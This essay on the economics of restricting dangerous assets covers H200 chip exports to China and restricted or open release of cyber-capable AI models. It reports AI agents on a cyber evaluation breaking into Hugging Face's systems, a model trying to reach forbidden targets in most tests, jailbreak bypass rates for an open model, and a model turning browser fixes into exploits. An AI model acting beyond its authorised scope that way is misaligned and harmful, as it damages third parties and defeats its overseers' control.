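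The H200 is an Nvidia chip for training and running AI models, two generations behind the company's best. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the government, according to JD Supra (2026). On 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips and began deciding case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) sets out the conditions.

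- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may be no more than half of the shipments to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must check who its own customers are and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment.

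These conditions address two kinds of harm. A delay to an American customer's order comes from scarcity, which an ordinary auction would settle by letting American customers bid for the chips. The military and strategic harm is an allocative externality, because it depends on who has the chips. The bureau wrote that it wanted to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The limit on shipments has the same logic, since it allows China more chips if Americans have more. In the two-developer example, too, a developer is harmed by being the only one without the input.

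The fee took the form of an import duty. The proclamation in Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips, with exemptions for chips used in American data centres and for several other domestic uses. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so chips sent to the United States for testing before export incur the duty, with no refund when they leave. The proclamation doesn't mention sales to China. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that it doesn't explicitly connect the duty to the export rule, although the two cover overlapping chips.

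The duty resembles the payments in the resale model, where the owner of an asset compensates everyone who could veto a sale. In that model each payment equals the harm, but the duty depends on the price of the chips. The same chip incurs the same duty whether it is used to recommend videos or to help design weapons. The government can still refuse the more dangerous sale, but the money gives it a reason to approve sales it would otherwise reject. Any allies that fear the same sales have no veto and receive nothing.

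Officials may also have wanted the sales for other reasons. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Kessler defended the policy in public, saying it would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

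American permission was not enough, because China's government also had a veto. By July more Chinese companies had licences to buy, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August China let in the first chips for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that in November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

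On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Republic World attributes Beijing's restrictions to a wish to depend less on American technology. Chinese chip makers lose customers when American chips enter the country, so China's veto also protects companies that are not part of the sale. In the resale model, a veto leads to the efficient outcome because the owner can pay whoever objects. Nvidia's arrangement included a payment to Washington but no known payment to Beijing. Even so, the chips in Hong Kong don't prove that the outcome is inefficient, because China's government may expect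 the sales to harm its chip industry more than they help its internet companies.

### Controls that follow the chips

A ban on chip sales to one country works poorly if companies there can rent the same chips elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the American government restricted sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared able to rent time on them in these countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that American regulators had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside the export rules.

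In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will give a company with headquarters or a parent in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold, given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), equals about 570 of the fastest chips that the January rule covers. Chips already installed in a data centre can also come under the rule if the centre starts to rent them to such a company. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

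The new rule treats the harm as coming from use of the chips rather than ownership, which makes a chip more like a hosted model. But a hosted model's owner can see its customers' requests and stop answering them, whereas the Commerce Department has to rely on data centres abroad to report who their customers are. Exporters must therefore keep records of these customer checks and treat a data centre that won't provide the information as a warning sign.

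Export policy has both tightened and loosened within a year, so it is hard to rely on. WilmerHale points out that the Commerce Department announced the November rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed. The government that holds the veto is made up of several agencies with different aims, whereas in the basic model each agent has a single set of interests.

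### The case for refusing, and the case against

The strongest evidence that export limits have an effect is that Chinese companies found ways around them. They would be unlikely to have rented chips in Malaysia or Singapore if equally good Chinese chips had been available. The rentals show that these companies valued the better chips, but not how much their use of those chips would harm others.

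OpenAI based its case for refusing SpaceX on the fact that companies by then part of SpaceX had already broken OpenAI's terms. These violations are better evidence of harm than a general fear of competition, but they support stricter terms as much as they support a refusal.

The most obvious cost of refusing to sell is lost revenue. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, while Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Both could be right at different times. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers the chips it withholds from data centres serving Chinese companies, but it would lose those sales if supply caught up with demand. Scarcity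 also makes refusing more effective, because the excluded company can't easily find another seller.

Refusing to sell to a rival achieves less when the rival has good substitutes. James reported that Chinese chips had already cornered China's market by the time the first H200s arrived. But Beijing was limiting imports, so the Chinese chips' market share doesn't show that customers preferred them. Substitutes seem to have been easier to find for coding tools. SpaceX offered other companies' models in the tool and, as Fortune reported, was training a new model jointly with Cursor before OpenAI announced its decision.

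Refusing to sell can also lead the excluded party to develop its own version sooner. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for years that keeping American chip makers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) recounts. The theory of auctions with externalities leaves this out because it takes the harms as given at the time of the sale. Suppose refusing would keep a competitor behind for three years, until it had its own chips, while selling would keep it dependent on the supplier for at least ten. Refusing is better if the next three years matter most, and selling is better if the supplier could use that dependence later.

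The events of 2026 cast some doubt on Huang's argument. When the United States allowed sales of the H200, China's government kept most of the chips out to encourage companies to use Chinese ones, so allowing sales wasn't enough to keep China dependent on Nvidia. The earlier restrictions may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, in which case permission came too late to test the argument properly. Or China may have planned to replace American chips whatever the United States did. The H200 case doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without the earlier restrictions.

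## Dangerous AI capabilities: copying, restricted release and paid restraint

People worry about chips and ordinary model access mainly because a competitor might gain from them. Some AI capabilities are closer to the nuclear weapons of the original model, because almost everyone is worse off if the wrong person has them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. In September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". Neither company offered the full capability to everyone willing to pay.

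A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the weights are the closest equivalent of the missile.

### How weights differ from a missile

Unlike a country that sells a missile, a developer that sells a copy of its model weights still has them and can sell another copy, so buying a copy doesn't keep the weights from a rival. Suppose a country values a capability at 10 and would lose 9 if its rival had it. If there were only one copy and the rival would otherwise get it, the country would pay up to 19. If the rival can get a copy anyway, the country's own copy prevents only the harm that comes from being weaker than the rival. If that harm is 3, the country would pay at most 13. The other 6 might come from criminals who get the capability through the rival, and the country's own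 copy wouldn't stop them.

A seller of copies may do best by supplying both sides. *War profiteering* (Vesperoni 2014) models a dealer who can arm one or both sides in a conflict over resources. If the two sides always divide all the resources between them, the dealer always does best by selling to both. The supplier with two competing developers was in a similar position. But most victims of a tool for attacking software are not buyers.

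Paying an owner not to sell can in principle still work when the asset can be copied, because the owner only has to refrain from selling, but it is hard to verify that the owner is still doing so. Ukraine had no warheads left to sell once the last of them had gone to Russia, whereas a developer that promised to delete its model weights could keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. A sensible payer would therefore pay in instalments for as long as the weights stayed unpublished. This would discourage publication, which everyone can see, but not a secret sale.

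Harm can also occur without any transfer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two dangers: malicious users, and a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorised. The second can happen while the developer is still testing the model. It had already happened with other OpenAI models, when agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone might also steal the weights. The status quo is therefore not harmless, contrary to the assumption in the basic economic model, and the developer resembles Lu's seller, whose own weapons frighten its neighbours.

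| Difference from a missile | What no longer holds | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can sell copies and keep the original | Buying the asset keeps it from a rival | People will pay to avoid being the only ones without it |
| Thieves can take it, and others can build an equivalent | If the owner doesn't sell, nobody suffers | A transfer can harm people who take no part in it |
| Accidents and misuse also hurt those who have it | Having the asset protects the holder | People will pay for nobody to have it |
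| Nobody can confirm deletion | One payment can buy permanent restraint | Instalments can discourage open publication |

### Choosing who gets Mythos and Astra

Anthropic said in its document on Mythos Preview's tests that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. Instead, it gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, which had to meet conditions before getting access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

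OpenAI sold its Astra model in two forms. Most customers would get a version trained to refuse harmful cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities first, and OpenAI would then extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to hinder some legitimate security work at launch.

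In both cases the developer chose who could use the dangerous capabilities, and recipients used the model online without receiving its weights. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, or directly from Anthropic. The developer could therefore cut off a recipient who misused the model, whereas a seller of missiles cannot withdraw them after delivery.

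In the theory, whether a recipient should have access depends on the effects on others as well as its own gain. Giving access to a company that maintains a widely used browser benefits more outsiders than giving it to a bank that repairs only its own systems, because the browser company can repair flaws for hundreds of millions of people. Access can also harm those left out. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so their access put competitors without the model at a disadvantage. Google competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic apparently judged that the benefit of repairing Google's software outweighed the disadvantage of helping a competitor.

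Each additional recipient also gives attackers another way in. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one such breach would be about 5 percent with 50 recipients and 18 percent with 200. Adding recipients is still worthwhile if they look after different software, but much less so if they would find the same flaws.

The developers also had commercial reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed the limited releases as marketing. In September it reported that OpenAI saw sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A developer that wanted only revenue might also start with large companies that run important software, so the choice of recipients doesn't show how much weight a developer gave to outsiders' interests.

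### Who repairs software that everyone uses

Repairing shared software invites free riding even after the access has gone to the right parties.

Suppose three companies use the same free software library. Finding and repairing its flaws would save each company 4 and cost whichever company did it 3. Any one of them would do the work if it were sure the others wouldn't. If each instead does the work with the same probability, a company is indifferent between doing it and leaving it to the others when there is a 3/4 chance that neither of the others does it. Each then does the work about 13 percent of the time, and there is about a 65 percent chance that nobody does. If the cost fell to 1, that chance would fall to 12.5 percent.

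Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project, which reduced the cost. Usage was normally priced at $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sent to the model and $125 per million that it wrote back. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that work on the security of open-source software, which often has no owner with enough money to do the work. Like the hospital company, a seller that wanted revenue and was able to commit to its threats could instead have charged everyone who would benefit and threatened to repair nothing if any of them refused.

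Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. By then, the work was limited by how quickly people could verify, report and repair flaws, rather than by how quickly they could find them. Free use of the model doesn't pay for those tasks. A maintainer who receives a long list of flaws bears most of the remaining cost, while everyone who uses the software benefits.

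Outsiders also benefit from learning what the partners find. The initial agreements required partners to keep their findings confidential, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic then let them publish. Publication helps people who haven't yet looked for the same flaw, but it also helps attackers if the flaw hasn't been fixed.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises an experiment Epoch ran in October. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The attacks needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 each. So repairing shared software benefits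 only the users who install the repair in time, and may harm the rest.

### Releasing the weights

Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, objects to letting a few closed-model companies decide who can defend themselves. It argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai planned to publish the model's weights after about two weeks of safety work and reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release.

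Publishing a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone permanently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, sets out the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Users can also remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. On the other hand, users get a model that no provider can change or take away and that keeps their data private, and researchers can study it.

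Several of the theory's results depend on the asset having an owner. A committed seller can make a different threat to each buyer because it decides who gets the asset. An open release gives the asset to everyone, so the owner can only threaten all the victims at once. In the resale model, the parties can undo a bad sale if the efficient owner buys the asset, but nobody can buy back a published AI model.

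The evidence on GLM-5.3 suggests that its safeguards gave little protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that restricted release is safer. They acknowledge that the model's capabilities can also help defenders. Hugging Face had used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also quotes a critic's reply that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

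### How long the lead lasts

The value of withholding a capability depends on how soon someone else will publish an equivalent. Researchers have measured this in several ways.

| Measurement | Open models compared with closed ones |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026, general capability | 4 months behind on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026, specific cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months behind |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated attacks on whole networks | Up to 7 months behind |
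| Epoch AI, October 2026, cyber capability | 6 to 7 months behind |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general capability, measured with an index that combines many tests, had widened slightly since October 2025. But AISI found that the gap in cyber capability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. AISI treats its network simulations as weaker evidence than its specific tasks because there are fewer of them and they include no one defending the network.

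Other tests seem to show open models much further behind. In a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, the American government's equivalent, the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These results are compatible with a lag of a few months. If the best closed models improve suddenly, a large gap in scores opens at once, but the lag in months becomes large only if open models take a long time to catch up.

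AISI's July figures couldn't show whether open models would catch up as quickly with the jump to Mythos Preview. The first evidence came with GLM-5.3, about five months after Mythos Preview. On a test that uses flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). This is a single test, run by Anthropic itself, but Epoch's October estimate of the lag is only slightly longer.

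### What a short lead is worth

Suppose attackers with a new capability would do 10 units of harm a month at first, and the harm would fall steadily to zero over 12 months as defenders used the same capability to repair software. If everyone got the capability at once, the total harm would be half of 10 × 12, or 60 units.

If the developer withheld the capability from everyone for four months, until somebody published an equivalent, the defenders would have made no repairs by then, and the same 60 of harm would follow four months later. If the developer instead gave it to defenders at the start, they would have finished a third of the repairs by the time attackers got the equivalent. The harm would start at 6.7 a month and fall steadily to zero over eight months, for a total of 26.7.

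In general, if the lead lasts *L* months and the repairs take *T* months, the share of the harm that remains is

(1 − L/T)².

| Time needed for repairs | Harm remaining with a 4-month lead | Harm remaining with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 44% | 17% |
| 36 months | 79% | 65% |

This is the main argument for restricted release over keeping a model secret. Anthropic used it when it launched Project Glasswing, writing that such capabilities would soon spread. The table also shows the argument's weakness, since old equipment in hospitals and factories may take years to repair, and a lead of a few months prevents only a small part of the harm from leaving it unrepaired.

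A short lead also weakens threats. Suppose the developer has given the capability to defenders and then threatens to publish the weights unless the potential victims pay. With a four-month lead and 12 months of repairs, publishing at the start would raise the total harm from 26.7 to 60, so the victims would pay at most 33.3. After two months they would pay at most 15, because two months of repairs would be done and an equivalent would be only two months away. After four months they would pay nothing. A missile's owner doesn't face this deadline, because its potential buyers usually can't get an equally good missile elsewhere a few months later.

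The short lead also makes it harder for a developer to get paid for staying silent. If several developers have similar capabilities, paying one to hold back does little good unless the others do too. Each could then demand the full value of restraint, since any one of them could cause the harm.

### Paying developers to hold back

So far, developers have slowed down without being paid to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be "Critical" as reasons for slowing down. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, then held back some larger training runs until stricter security was in place. It restarted the largest on 28 August. OpenAI acted on its own safety concerns rather than through a bargain with competitors, and a developer that leads by several months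 loses little by pausing for two weeks.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to a bargain in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

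None of these proposals involves paying anyone not to sell or build. Each party would instead hold back in return for the others doing the same, because each could both cause harm and suffer it. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to pause for a year. If only one pauses, the other gains 3 and the one that pauses loses 4. If neither does, each loses 2 from the risks of moving fast. If both do, nobody gains or loses. Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so a promise to pause is worthless unless somebody can check it.

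Now suppose that inspectors would detect cheating with probability *q*, early enough for the other developer to resume and leave both with a loss of 2. Cheating doesn't pay if

3(1 − q) − 2q ≤ 0,

which means that *q* must be at least 0.6. If an outsider also paid each developer 1 for a year with no detected violation, the required *q* would fall to 0.5. So payment could partly replace verification, but it couldn't replace much of it cheaply.

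Independent evaluators inside a company could raise *q* considerably, since a large training run involves many people and a lot of equipment. They could also check who had access to a model, but they couldn't easily confirm that no copy of the weights had left the company. A dialogue between governments provides less verification, though an incident channel might help one side learn that the other had a problem.

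The threat behind such an agreement is more believable than that of the inventor with a patent, because each developer threatens to continue if the other does, and it would continue anyway. The inventor had to threaten a sale that would cost it money. But if the two leaders paused for longer than their lead, a third developer outside the agreement could overtake them, although one that learns by imitating them would probably slow down too.

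It's hard to see who would pay money for restraint. Those who would gain most are the millions of people who use vulnerable software, and like the consumers in the patent example, they are too many to organise. A government could pay on their behalf, but rewarding developers for holding back dangerous capabilities would also reward them for building those capabilities. It might have to pay every new developer that reached the same level. Jehiel and colleagues found it similarly hard to imagine a credible agreement in which the United States paid possible buyers of nuclear material not to buy it.

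### Keeping capabilities scarce by force

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should treat advanced AI more like nuclear material. They wanted states to track advanced chips, protect weights from theft and build safeguards into models, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They also proposed deterrence between rival states. A government that feared another's attempt to dominate through AI could sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage such attempts.

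In the basic model, a country harmed by a rival's project can only pay the rival to hold back or bear the loss. Sabotage gives it a third option. If the project would cost the country 45 and it could destroy the project for 10, it won't pay more than 10 for restraint. The threat of sabotage also gives the rival a reason to hold back without being paid. But this works only if the country can find the project in time and is willing to risk retaliation.

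Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to see how far a rival had got and couldn't be confident that sabotage would stop it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to nonproliferation itself in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that controls on something so easily copied would be difficult to enforce, and that concentrating AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. They preferred to strengthen defences.

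Z.ai published its model within months of Mythos Preview, which supports their doubts about enforcement but doesn't show that controls are useless. A four-month lead allows time for a third of the repairs in a 12-month programme, and stronger controls on chips and weights might lengthen it. The two approaches also depend on each other, because a lead is valuable mainly for the repairs it allows.

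### Negotiators that can bind themselves

In the resale model, firms couldn't make enforceable promises, so the asset went to the wrong owner. Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how AI systems can work with each other and with people, have asked whether software could overcome this problem. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting.

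The two developers deciding whether to pause could each submit a program that pauses if the other's program is identical to it and continues otherwise. Both would then pause. A developer that submitted a program that always continues would lose 2 instead of nothing, because its competitor would continue too. Neither has a reason to cheat, even though they meet only once and nobody inspects them afterwards.

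The same ability makes threats believable. A program could publish the weights unless the victims paid 33, even though publishing would bring its owner nothing. A human owner might back down if they refused, but the program wouldn't, and victims who could read it would know that. Adam Kalai and colleagues proved in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) that when two players can make their commitments conditional on each other's, any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium. That includes the mutual pause, but also outcomes in which one side takes almost everything. The committed seller's scheme was likewise efficient but bad for the buyers.

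Two programs might also bind themselves to incompatible demands, and then both would carry out their threats. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a partial remedy called safe Pareto improvements. Before the programs negotiate, their owners agree to replace the most destructive actions with less harmful ones that the programs will treat the same way. The programs bargain as they would have otherwise, but if they fail to agree, the damage is smaller. The owners can agree to this without predicting who would have won.

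Present AI systems can't offer the readable commitments that these results require. Nobody can read a large model's future behaviour from its weights, so developers have to test it. In one of OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Such tests provide useful evidence about behaviour under the tested conditions, but they don't guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere. A negotiator's owner could also show the other side one model and run a different one afterwards. Proving that it hasn't switched models is difficult for the same reason as proving that it has deleted a copy.

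Parties could instead rely on contracts or on money held by someone both sides trust. A court can enforce a promise to pause in return for payment but will generally refuse to enforce a promise to attack unless paid. Software that operates without a court would enforce both kinds of promise.
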